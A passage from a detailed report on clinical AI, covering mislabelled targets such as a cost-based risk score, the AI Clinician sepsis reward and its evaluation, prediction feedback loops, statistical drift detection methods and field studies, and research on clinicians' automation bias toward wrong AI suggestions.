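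That second figure comes from a simulation. The researchers also worked with the developer on an actual repair, which kept the same kind of model but trained it to predict a combination of health and cost. This reduced bias by 84%, measured as the number of extra chronic conditions that Black patients had compared with White patients at the same score.

### The AI Clinician and its reward

A system that recommends treatment also has a target, which is harder to choose. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program looks for the sequence of actions that earns the highest total reward. For each four-hour period, their system chose one of 25 dose combinations of intravenous fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. The reward was +100 if the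 patient survived and −100 if the patient died. They estimated that the system's choices were better on average than the doctors', and found that deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses it recommended.

A reward given only at the end reflects the outcome patients care about most, but it gives the program very little information to learn from. The program isn't penalized for a dangerous dose on the first day if the patient survives, and it gets the same reward for survival with lasting disability as for full recovery.

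The evaluation drew at least as much criticism. Nobody had treated a patient on the system's advice, so the developers had to estimate its effect from patients whose doctors had chosen much the same treatment as it recommended. If a doctor's choice matches the recommendation half the time, the chance of a match in ten successive decisions is 1 in 1,024, so 10,000 records would contain only about ten complete matches. Statisticians can give near matches partial weight, but a few patients may still dominate the result. The death rate was low among patients whose treatment matched, but this may be because doctors' choices match the software's recommendations most often in easier cases.

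In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) asked whether a system had data on everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, how many patients supported its estimate, and whether its advice would make sense at the bedside. Several co-authors had helped develop the AI Clinician. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) were more critical. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, they examined the system's recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether the advice was sound.

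The developers replied that year with a longer explanation of their methods. A more substantial answer came in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), by Festor, Jia and colleagues, some of whom had built the original system. They defined four hazardous situations in sepsis treatment and found that the AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices than doctors in three of them, with no clear difference in the fourth. They then added a penalty for hazardous choices to the reward, and the retrained system was safer without appearing to perform worse. This addresses part of the complaint about the reward but does little to address the complaint about evaluation, because the new results also came from stored records.

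### Why routine monitoring misses a wrong target

Monitoring usually means comparing a model's predictions with the label and looking for a decline in accuracy. There was no such decline in the cost software or in the earlier example of a model trained on transfers to intensive care. The cost software predicted cost well and would have kept passing any monthly check against cost. Comparing performance with the previous year's would not reveal the problem either, because the label was wrong from the start.

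A measurement from a separate source can reveal a wrong label. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with chronic illness, which the developer had not used as the target. For a sepsis alert, the equivalent would be deaths or time to treatment. These outcomes depend on many things besides the model, so a hospital needs a comparison group, which is harder to arrange than an accuracy check. Kamran and colleagues' method is easier. It counts only the predictions made before anyone acted, which the hospital can identify from the order times it already has.

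Checking results for different groups of patients can also work, but only against an independent measure. A hospital that checked the cost software against cost, separately for Black and White patients, would have found little wrong. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study has a similar weakness. It checked the new sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no group for which the model did much better or worse than the group's rate of sepsis would suggest. But the study counts a patient as having sepsis only if somebody ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If doctors tend to overlook sepsis in one group, the overlooked patients count as not having it, and a model that also misses them is scored as correct. To find these patients, a physician would have to read a sample of the records, including those of patients nobody treated.

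### Predictions that change the outcome

Even with the right label, using a model changes the outcomes by which people later judge it. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients and correctly gives each a 40% risk, so that 40 would develop sepsis without intervention. Nurses respond to the alerts, and early treatment prevents 20 of those 40 cases.

| | Predicted | Without the alert | With the alert |
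|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Alerts that look correct | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The hospital's records now contain 20 cases where the model predicted 40. The model appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two, as it would if its calibration had badly decayed. If an engineer lowers the scores to correct this apparent error, some patients will drop below the alert threshold, staff will stop treating them early, and the sepsis will return. Van Calster and colleagues explain why the records can't show whether the model was wrong or treatment prevented the other cases: nobody observes what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. The protocol *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* anticipates the same problem with a chest pain model already in use, because acting on its predictions changes both the mix of patients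 and the link between their test results and the outcome.

A harmful prediction can appear accurate because doctors act on it. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with severe brain injuries, 30 would survive with full treatment. A model trained at a hospital where doctors used to withdraw treatment early predicts that only 10 will survive. Doctors trust it and withdraw treatment from 70 of the patients, all of whom die. Of the 30 who still get full treatment, 9 survive. The model predicted 10 survivors and the hospital records 9, so its calibration seems almost perfect, although 21 people died who would have survived with full treatment. Retraining on these records would make the next version predict slightly fewer survivors.

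Sepsis alerts can also inflate their own measured accuracy, though the effect is milder. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and researchers later use these orders as part of the definition of who had sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the new Epic model's accuracy. They suggest the effect was probably small, because the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably when the hospitals switched versions and staff had already been getting alerts from the old one. But these reasons only address the change of version, so they don't rule out that alerts from either version had been adding to the number of recorded cases all along.

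The cleanest remedy is to hide some of the model's predictions from staff. Before launch, a hospital can run the model in shadow mode, recording its output without showing it to staff, as Finlayson and colleagues suggest when a model moves to a new setting. After launch, the hospital could hide the alerts for a randomly chosen share of patients and compare their outcomes with those of the rest. This would show whether the predictions are accurate and whether acting on them helps. Few hospitals will want to hide alerts once staff rely on them. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of the Epic model silently, but the four health systems were already depending on them for patient care.

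## Methods for detecting drift, 2019 to 2026

A hospital that can't hide its alerts from staff has to look for drift in the data from ordinary use. The model's inputs and outputs are available immediately, but labels arrive days or months later, if at all. Drift detection methods differ mainly in which of these data they need. A test that needs only inputs is inexpensive and fast, but it provides the weakest evidence about whether the model has become less accurate.

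### Comparing the inputs

An input test compares recent patients with a reference group from a period when the model worked well. The reference doesn't have to be the developer's training data, which are seldom available for commercial products. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) simulates the monitoring of a tumour classifier and uses slides from three sites as its reference instead of the training data.

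For a single variable, such as age or a blood test, a common tool is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{old}(x) - F_{new}(x) \right|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of patients whose value is $x$ or lower, so $D$ is the largest gap between the two groups' shares at any value. Suppose 50% of last year's patients had a blood lactate of 1.5 mmol/L or lower, compared with 38% of this month's. If no other lactate value gives a larger gap, $D$ is 0.12.

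With $n$ patients in each group and no real change, $D$ will exceed about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$ only 5% of the time. That limit is 0.19 for groups of 100 and 0.086 for groups of 500, so a gap of 0.12 could easily be chance in the smaller groups but probably not in the larger ones. With 50,000 patients in each group, the limit falls below 0.01, so a gap of 0.01 triggers an alarm even though it may make no difference to the model's accuracy.

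Testing each input separately at the 5% level would give four or five false alarms per round for a model with 91 inputs. It also misses changes in how inputs combine. For example, if low blood pressure was once common among a hospital's young patients and is now common among its old ones, the overall spread of ages and of blood pressures may be unchanged.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids both problems by comparing whole patients. It uses a similarity score $k$, which is close to 1 for two nearly identical patients and close to 0 for two very different ones:

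$$MMD^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

The first term is the average similarity between two patients from the old group, the second is the same for the new group, and the third compares one patient from each group. Suppose the averages within the groups are 0.40 and 0.42. If the average across the groups is 0.41, the sum is zero and the groups look alike. If it is 0.35, the sum is 0.12, because patients resemble their own group more than the other.

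To judge whether such a value could be due to chance, software usually runs a permutation test. It pools the patients, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the MMD, perhaps 999 times. If 5 of the 999 shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + 5)/1,000, or 0.006, so chance alone would seldom produce a difference this large.

Medical images contain too many pixels to compare directly, so researchers first compress each image into a shorter list of numbers. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared ways of doing this in *Failing Loudly* (2019) and found that the chance of detecting a change depends on the type of change and the compression method. Later medical studies borrowed their approach. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, for example, simulated shifts in a collection of 186,266 retinal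 photographs and concluded that effective detection tools exist. It still recommended testing the tools on shifts encountered by a real deployed product before anyone relies on them.

### Watching the outputs

The alert rate is the simplest output to watch. If a model normally flags 10% of patients and a hospital admits 1,000 patients a month, the monthly rate will nearly always stay between about 7% and 13% if only chance is affecting it. In spring 2020, the share of patients with a sepsis alert jumped from 9% to 21%, a change that would have stood out immediately.

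An alert rate is easy to misread because it rises when more patients are ill, even if the model has not drifted, and it can stay level while the model flags the wrong people.

Guan and colleagues also suggest monitoring the model's confidence, for example through the entropy of its output. For a model that chooses among several diagnoses with probabilities $p_i$, the entropy is $-\sum p_i \ln p_i$. It is zero when the model puts all the probability on one diagnosis and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. Rising entropy suggests the model is receiving cases it cannot classify clearly. Steady entropy is weaker evidence that the model is working properly, because an unfamiliar input can produce a confident wrong answer.

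An MMD test can also compare a model's outputs. If a classifier gives probabilities for 14 findings on a chest X-ray, each patient's output is a list of 14 numbers, and the test compares this month's lists with last year's. Researchers call this black-box shift detection because it needs no access to the model's internals. Input changes that don't affect the predictions don't trigger the test, which avoids many pointless alarms.

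### Measuring errors once labels arrive

With labels, staff can count the model's errors directly. Suppose a model was wrong in 10% of cases when a hospital accepted it, and the hospital wants to know promptly if the error rate rises to 20%. A cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM), a technique from factory quality control, keeps a running score:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + w_t)$$

The weight $w_t$ is $\ln(0.20/0.10) = +0.693$ if the model got case $t$ wrong and $\ln(0.80/0.90) = -0.118$ if it was right. Each ratio compares the probability of that result at a 20% error rate with its probability at a 10% rate. The score can't fall below zero, so a long run of correct answers can't offset later errors.

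With an illustrative alarm threshold of 3, five errors in a row trigger the alarm, since 5 × 0.693 is 3.47. More often the score rises unevenly. For example, the sequence wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong, wrong gives scores of 0.69, 0.58, 1.27, 1.96, 1.84, 2.54 and 3.23, the last of which triggers the alarm.

At the old error rate, the score tends to drift down by 0.037 per case and so stays near zero. At the new rate the average step is

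$$0.20 \times 0.693 - 0.80 \times 0.118 = +0.044$$

Dividing 3 by this step gives a first-order estimate of about 68 labelled cases to an alarm. (The true average is somewhat lower, because the estimate ignores the floor at zero.) If only one patient in ten gets a label, 68 labelled cases means some 680 patients. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay:

| Threshold | Labelled cases to a true alarm | Patients, if one in ten gets a label | Labelled cases between false alarms |
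|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68 | 680 | roughly 600 |
| 4 | 90 | 900 | roughly 1,800 |
| 5 | 113 | 1,130 | roughly 5,000 |

Raising the threshold by one point delays detection by about 23 more labelled cases and cuts the rate of false alarms to about a third. The right threshold depends on how much harm a few extra weeks of errors would do and how much work a false alarm causes.

CUSUM charts also work for continuous measurements. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) describes a version in which the score grows when a value exceeds its usual mean by more than an allowance, often half a standard deviation. The usual threshold for the score is four standard deviations.

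*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used CUSUM to track the sensitivity of a cancer detector, including under simulated changes in particular patient groups, and reported few false alarms and short delays. A real hospital would wait longer for evidence about a small group. If a group made up a tenth of the patients in the earlier example, collecting 68 labelled cases from it would require about 6,800 patients.

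A hospital also cannot safely copy a threshold from elsewhere. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) ran CUSUM charts on the difference in error rates between groups of synthetic patients with 16 diseases. Missed shifts and false alarms depended much more on which random set of patients the software generated than on the disease. The study is small and involves no real patients, but its advice against copying thresholds is sensible because chance differences between groups of patients exist in real hospitals too.

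### Late labels and biased samples

The delay in the table doesn't include the wait for the first labels. For a model that predicts death within 14 days, labels are complete only 14 days after each prediction. A hospital with 20 new patients a day needs another 34 days to reach 680 patients, so the alarm sounds about 48 days after the change. By then the model has made roughly 96 more errors than it would have at the old rate.

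Which patients get a label matters as much as how many. If doctors order a confirming test only when the model raises an alert, the hospital learns about false alarms but not about missed cases. This problem is particularly serious for software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists report a random selection of these X-rays.

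Random re-reading is slow to detect rare errors. Suppose the software misses an abnormality in 0.5% of the images it calls normal and the rate doubles to 1%. A CUSUM chart built for this change, again with a threshold of 3, would need about 1,500 re-read images to detect it. A radiologist who checked 100 a month would take 15 months. Checking more images would shorten the delay but use up some of the time the software was meant to save.

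A sample can also become unrepresentative. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, describe a hospital that checks 90 men and 10 women each month to match its patient population. If the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, the sample gives an error rate of 9.2%. If the hospital's patients then become 90% women, the true error rate rises to 18.8%, but the sample still gives 9.2% until someone changes its proportions. An input test would reveal the change in patients and prompt the correction.

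Labels that a program extracts from doctors' notes can also drift, for instance when doctors change how they write. If staff act on a model's warnings, successful treatment can look like model error, as with the sepsis alerts.

### Why repeated tests need sequential methods

An ordinary test's 5% false-alarm rate applies only to a single use. A hospital that repeats the test every month on new patients has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes ($1 - 0.95^{12}$). Testing after every patient and stopping at the first significant result raises that chance further.

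Sequential methods control false alarms over the whole monitoring period. CUSUM controls the average time between false alarms, while other methods cap the probability of ever raising one. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks a running measure of a model's errors after deployment and compares it with the level before deployment. The method limits the probability of a false alarm while trying to keep detection delay short.

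### Estimating deterioration without labels

In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) tried to detect a loss of accuracy without waiting for outcomes. Their method, D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), relies on many slightly different models being able to fit the same training data about equally well. These models mostly agree on patients like those in the training data but are more likely to disagree on unfamiliar patients. When they disagree, at least some of them must be wrong.

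1. *Train.* The developer trains a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible answers for each patient. The average of that range is the model's official prediction.
2. *Calibrate.* The software takes a random batch of $m$ patients from the original population, whom it did not use for training. It draws $K$ alternative sets of predictions for the batch and counts how often each set differs from the official predictions. It keeps the highest rate:

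$$\phi = \max_{k \le K} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}_i^{(k)} \neq \bar{y}_i\}$$

Here $\bar{y}_i$ is the official prediction for patient $i$, and $\hat{y}_i^{(k)}$ is the prediction in alternative set $k$. Repeating this with many batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
3. *Deploy.* The software calculates $\phi$ in the same way for a batch of new patients and raises an alarm if the result is higher than in all but a fraction $\alpha$ of the calibration batches.

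Suppose each batch has 50 patients and 90% of the calibration batches had a maximum disagreement below 10%. If one alternative set of predictions now differs from the official set for 6 of 50 new patients, the disagreement is 12%, and D3M raises an alarm at $\alpha$ = 0.10. D3M needs neither labels nor the original training data at this stage, which helps hospitals that can't keep another institution's records.

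If the patients have not changed, the false-alarm rate is close to $\alpha$ for each batch. At $\alpha$ = 0.10, a hospital that tests a batch every week should expect about five false alarms a year. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, with enough patients, an idealised version of D3M detects harmful shifts and keeps false alarms low during harmless ones. The proof covers two-way classification and assumes that the correct answer for any input stays the same, so it excludes concept drift. The practical version only approximates the idealised version, because it samples alternative models instead of searching for the most divergent model.

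In benchmark tests, D3M detected the shift between tumour slides from different hospitals in 89% of tests with batches of 10 images and 99% with batches of 50. It was much less reliable on a small heart-disease dataset, detecting the shift in 38%, 25% and 69% of tests with batches of 10, 20 and 50 patients. The drop at 20 patients is probably noise, since results varied widely between runs.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested D3M on records from general internal medicine, using a model that predicted death within 14 days. They trained the model on patients from before 2018 and tested it on successive half-years after that. The model's accuracy hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms, while several rival methods raised more. In a second test, they trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added increasing numbers of patients from other age groups. Accuracy fell clearly, and D3M and every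 rival method detected the change. D3M's main advantage in these hospital data was therefore that it raised fewer false alarms than several rivals. The age shift was artificial and larger than most hospitals are likely to see.

### The case for treating monitoring as hypothesis testing

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should choose their tests and error rates in advance instead of checking a model when someone suspects a problem. They cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

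They propose separate tests for a change in the data and a loss of performance. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the distributions of the data before and after deployment, and $M_0$ and $M_1$ are the model's performance in those periods, the default assumptions are

$$H_0: p_0 = p_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_0: M_0 - M_1 \le \tau$$

A significant result means the data would be surprising if the test's assumption were true. In the performance test, $\tau$ is the largest drop in performance the hospital will accept. Setting $\tau$ is a clinical decision, and it lets the test ignore drops too small to matter. A significant change in the data leads to a performance test. If that test shows a significant loss, the hospital looks for the patients affected, collects labels for them, and recalibrates the model.

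The strongest argument for a written test over a vague commitment to "monitor performance" is that two hospitals following the same test can compare their results, and a regulator can check the test's error rates.

Formal tests don't solve the shortage of labels, as Dolin and colleagues acknowledge, and a non-significant result can be falsely reassuring. If accuracy falls from 90% to 85% and a hospital has 100 labelled cases, a one-sided test at the 5% level will miss the fall about half the time. Written plans should therefore state the test's false-alarm rate and the smallest decline it can reliably detect.

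The order of the tests is also risky, because the performance test never runs if the data test misses a change. Dolin and colleagues include a test for concept drift, but it needs labels, and a hospital that has labels might as well test performance regularly, whether or not the data have changed.

### Chest X-rays through COVID-19

Kore and colleagues studied the arrival of COVID-19, a large natural change, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken from 78,542 adults between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. They used a model to detect 14 abnormalities and a program to extract the labels from radiologists' reports.

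The MMD test compared groups of 500 images from different months, with a 30-day gap between groups. Its input combined a compressed version of each image with the model's 14 outputs. The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both with a delay. The model's average AUROC barely changed.

Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor guide to whether the data have changed. That is true, but a hospital mainly needs to know whether the model still works, and the stable AUROC suggested that it did. This evidence was not conclusive, because COVID-19 was not one of the 14 labels and an average can hide worse performance on a single finding. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of patients, scores for individual abnormalities moved more than the averages did, but they were also noisy.

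The detector was more sensitive to some artificial changes than to others. It detected an increase in patients aged 18 to 35 when they made up an extra 5% of the sample, but patients over 65, or inpatients, had to make up an extra 30% before the result was significant. The researchers could not explain the difference. With 500 images in each group, the test never detected an increase in male patients, even when they made up an extra 50% of the sample, but with 4,000 images it detected an increase of 40%. A small hospital might need months to collect that many X-rays.

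### Harmful shifts across seven hospitals

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues measured both data shifts and the harm they caused. They followed 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to August 2020. Their model predicted every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data up to 2018 and used a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test on its outputs to detect shifts.

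The test detected shifts between younger and older patients, for patients who came from nursing homes or other acute hospitals, and when a model moved from community hospitals to academic ones. It found no shift between the sexes, and it missed the change when two hospitals introduced a more sensitive blood test for troponin, a marker of heart damage. It did detect a change in how often another hospital ordered two other blood tests, BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of clotting).

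Several of these shifts came with a loss of accuracy. When a model moved from community to academic hospitals, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system when BNP testing changed, and by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases when D-dimer testing changed. A clinician might not expect the frequency of BNP tests, which assess the heart, to affect predictions for patients with neurological disease. The researchers examined many subgroups, so chance may have exaggerated some of the largest falls.

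For COVID-19, the test found no shift over the whole period but found one in April 2020, during the first wave. Monitoring over short windows therefore detected a change that comparing longer periods had diluted.

The study also reports that updating the model after an alarm raised its AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving it locked during the pandemic. That is hard to believe, because even if the updated model had been perfect, the locked one would have scored at most 0.56, little better than guessing. An improvement is plausible, but one this large needs independent confirmation.

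The Canadian studies are not fully independent of one another. Kore and Subasri both worked on the two field studies, and two of Subasri's other co-authors also worked on D3M. All the hospitals in the field studies are in or near Toronto.

### A British test of routine monitoring

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested whether hospitals could run such methods on products they had bought. They installed a monitoring platform at two large NHS trusts and passed stored chest X-rays through two commercial AI products. Only summary results left each hospital. Some of the researchers were affiliated with Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

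The platform adjusted its CUSUM charts for the mix of patients. For each abnormality, it first estimated from a patient's age and sex the probability $p$ that the AI would report it. It then tested whether the odds of a report had doubled or halved. For a doubling, the weights are

$$w = \ln\frac{2}{1+p} \text{ if the AI reports the abnormality,} \qquad w = -\ln(1+p) \text{ if not}$$

A report adds 0.60 to the score if the expected probability was 10%, but only 0.29 if it was 50%. An influx of older patients, who have more abnormalities, therefore raises the score less than an unexplained rise in reports. Each threshold allows a false alarm in about 5% of 5,000 simulated stable periods.

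The outputs were stable for most abnormalities, and most of the unusual images had fixable quality problems. These results came from only one trust, because the platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days and the researchers extracted the other trust's data too late. The study shows that a hospital can run this kind of monitoring. It does not show that the charts would detect a dangerous change, because the researchers did not introduce one and had no labels to check the alarms against.

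The platform also tracked how often clinicians accepted the AI's findings. Agreement rose at one site, which may be an early sign of automation bias.

### Harmless changes and hidden ones

The main objection to drift tests without labels is that many input changes are harmless and some harmful changes don't affect the inputs. Both the pandemic X-rays and the D3M study's half-yearly hospital data support the first point, because the patients changed but overall accuracy stayed about the same.

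In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal numbers that two public chest X-ray classifiers use to represent each image, choosing changes that do not affect the final layer's output. Every prediction stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. A maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while the same test on the outputs raised none. The test on the internal numbers correctly detected a change, but that change could not have harmed anyone through the models' predictions.

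They also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and changes in brightness. Across both models, the internal test raised an alarm 97% of the time and the output test 52%. But in 22 of the 60 cases, a measure of the models' calibration error fell.

The average shift in predicted probabilities was the best warning sign of a worse Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. An internal signal was better at warning of a fall in AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk. A hospital should therefore choose its signal according to whether staff use the model's exact risk estimates or only its ranking of patients.

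Both main models were weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the study's own minimum of 0.75. The result with unchanged predictions also held for two better models, and it is convincing because it follows from how the final layer works. The comparison of warning signals is less certain because artificial blur may not resemble the changes seen in hospitals.

No method without labels can detect concept drift if the mix of inputs $P(X)$ stays the same, however many patients it examines. A locked model then produces the same mix of outputs, and D3M's disagreement rate, which also depends only on the inputs, stays at its normal level. Suppose a model predicts which patients will return to hospital within a month, and the hospital starts a home-nursing programme that halves the number who do. The same kinds of patients arrive and get the same scores, which are now about twice as high as they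 should be.

None of the field studies tested concept drift that left the inputs and outputs unchanged. Kore and colleagues and Subasri and colleagues looked for changes in patients, images or testing, and the proof for D3M assumes there is no concept drift. The evidence that label-free methods detect harm therefore comes from cases where the inputs or outputs also changed.

Input drift and concept drift often occur together. COVID-19 changed both what chest X-rays looked like and what a fever meant, so an input alarm could have led someone to a problem that the test could not measure. This is the best argument for input and output tests, and Kore and colleagues recommend using them to decide when to pay for new labels. A hospital could label a random tenth of its patients at all times to detect concept drift, and increase the share to half when a drift test signals a change. In the CUSUM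 example, this increase would cut the number of patients needed to confirm a doubled error rate from about 680 to 136.

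## Tests of whether clinicians catch AI errors, 2019 to 2026

Drift tests check whether a model's performance has worsened across hundreds of patients. The main protection against a single wrong output is usually the clinician who reads it. Many AI devices reached the market as aids, on the understanding that a doctor would review each result and catch any mistakes.

There is a good argument for relying on clinicians to catch AI errors. Suppose an AI misses 10% of the cancers on a set of scans and a radiologist misses 20%. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 2% (0.10 × 0.20). Many breast screening programmes have two people read every mammogram for the same reason. The clinician may also have information that the AI lacks, such as how ill the patient looks, and can dismiss an output that makes no sense. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*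 (2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes the hope that person and software will catch each other's errors, but adds that recent studies cast doubt on it.

The radiologist's errors and the AI's may be related for two reasons. A faint tumour can be hard for both to detect. The radiologist may also look less carefully, or abandon a correct opinion, after seeing the AI's answer. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it. Researchers can measure it by showing clinicians wrong AI answers and counting how many they accept.

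### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed an AI had suggested a category for each one. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

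| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, an inexperienced radiologist typically got two or three right, and a very experienced one got five or six.

The effect in ordinary practice may be smaller. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that no real AI made the suggestions. Few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time. According to Diagnostic Imaging, Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had no readings without AI for comparison. Some of the 12 mammograms may simply have been difficult to read.

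In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial AI product with ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then assessed them again six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. It had missed the cancer in 14 and marked something suspicious in another 14 where there was no cancer.

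| Cases the AI got wrong | AI alone | Readers alone | Readers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 missed cancers: share found | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| 14 false alarms: share correctly cleared | 0% | 21% | 39% |

(The zeros follow from how the researchers chose the cases, and the other figures are medians.)

Readers with AI did better on the false alarms than either the readers or the AI alone. Practice may explain part of this, since readers always did the round with AI second. But practice should also have helped them find the cancers the AI missed, which makes the fall from 71% to 39% more convincing. Readers can examine a mark on the image and reject it, but when the AI misses a cancer there is no mark, and readers seem to have taken this as a sign that the breast was healthy.

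Eye-tracking showed a slight change in how the readers searched. On the missed cancers, they fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it. This difference looks too small to explain by itself the fall in detection.

An AI that misses 10% of cancers leaves 100 of every 1,000 for the reader to find. A reader would miss 29 of those if they performed as the NHS readers did alone, but 61 if they performed as those readers did with AI. The study was small, and two-thirds of its mammograms showed cancer, so these figures are only a rough guide to real screening.

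Experience may help more with false alarms than with missed disease. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in brain arteries. Inexperienced readers rated scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked a false aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions. The NHS readers, who were also experienced, coped well with false marks but still missed cancers that the AI had not marked.

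### Biased predictions and explanations

Clinicians who can see the reasons for an AI prediction might notice when those reasons are bad. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Participants saw predictions from a standard model for some patients and from a model the researchers had systematically biased for others. The Hospitalist reports that 226 participants also saw explanations and 231 did not.

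Participants were right about 73% of the time without AI. A standard prediction with an explanation raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that a biased prediction lowered accuracy to 61.7%, or to 63.9% with an explanation. The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that was not statistically significant.

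With explanations, standard predictions raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 points and biased ones lowered it by 9.1. If those averages held in practice, the AI would improve accuracy overall as long as less than about a third of its predictions were biased (4.4 ÷ 13.5). But if the bias affected only older patients, for example, they would bear all the harm while the hospital's average accuracy went up.

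Explanations may add little even when a model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a map of the image areas that had influenced the AI raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that could be due to chance.

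### Advice from language models

A language model can explain its answers fluently and cite sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians gave 736 answers to clinical questions, first alone and then with a model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

Citations made the physicians more likely to follow both good and bad advice. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the correct answer 77% of the time if a cited source seemed to support it and 34% of the time if none did. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the bad advice 35% of the time if a cited source seemed to support it and 92% if none did. The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the advice, so some may have rated a source as supportive because they already liked the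 answer.

Training physicians to evaluate AI output critically does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included such training. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. If the other three cases were unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

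The average benefit of such advice also varies. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses. In the second, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the third, by Everett and colleagues in 2026, physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. Physicians working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in any of the three trials.

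### Trials in which AI improved detection

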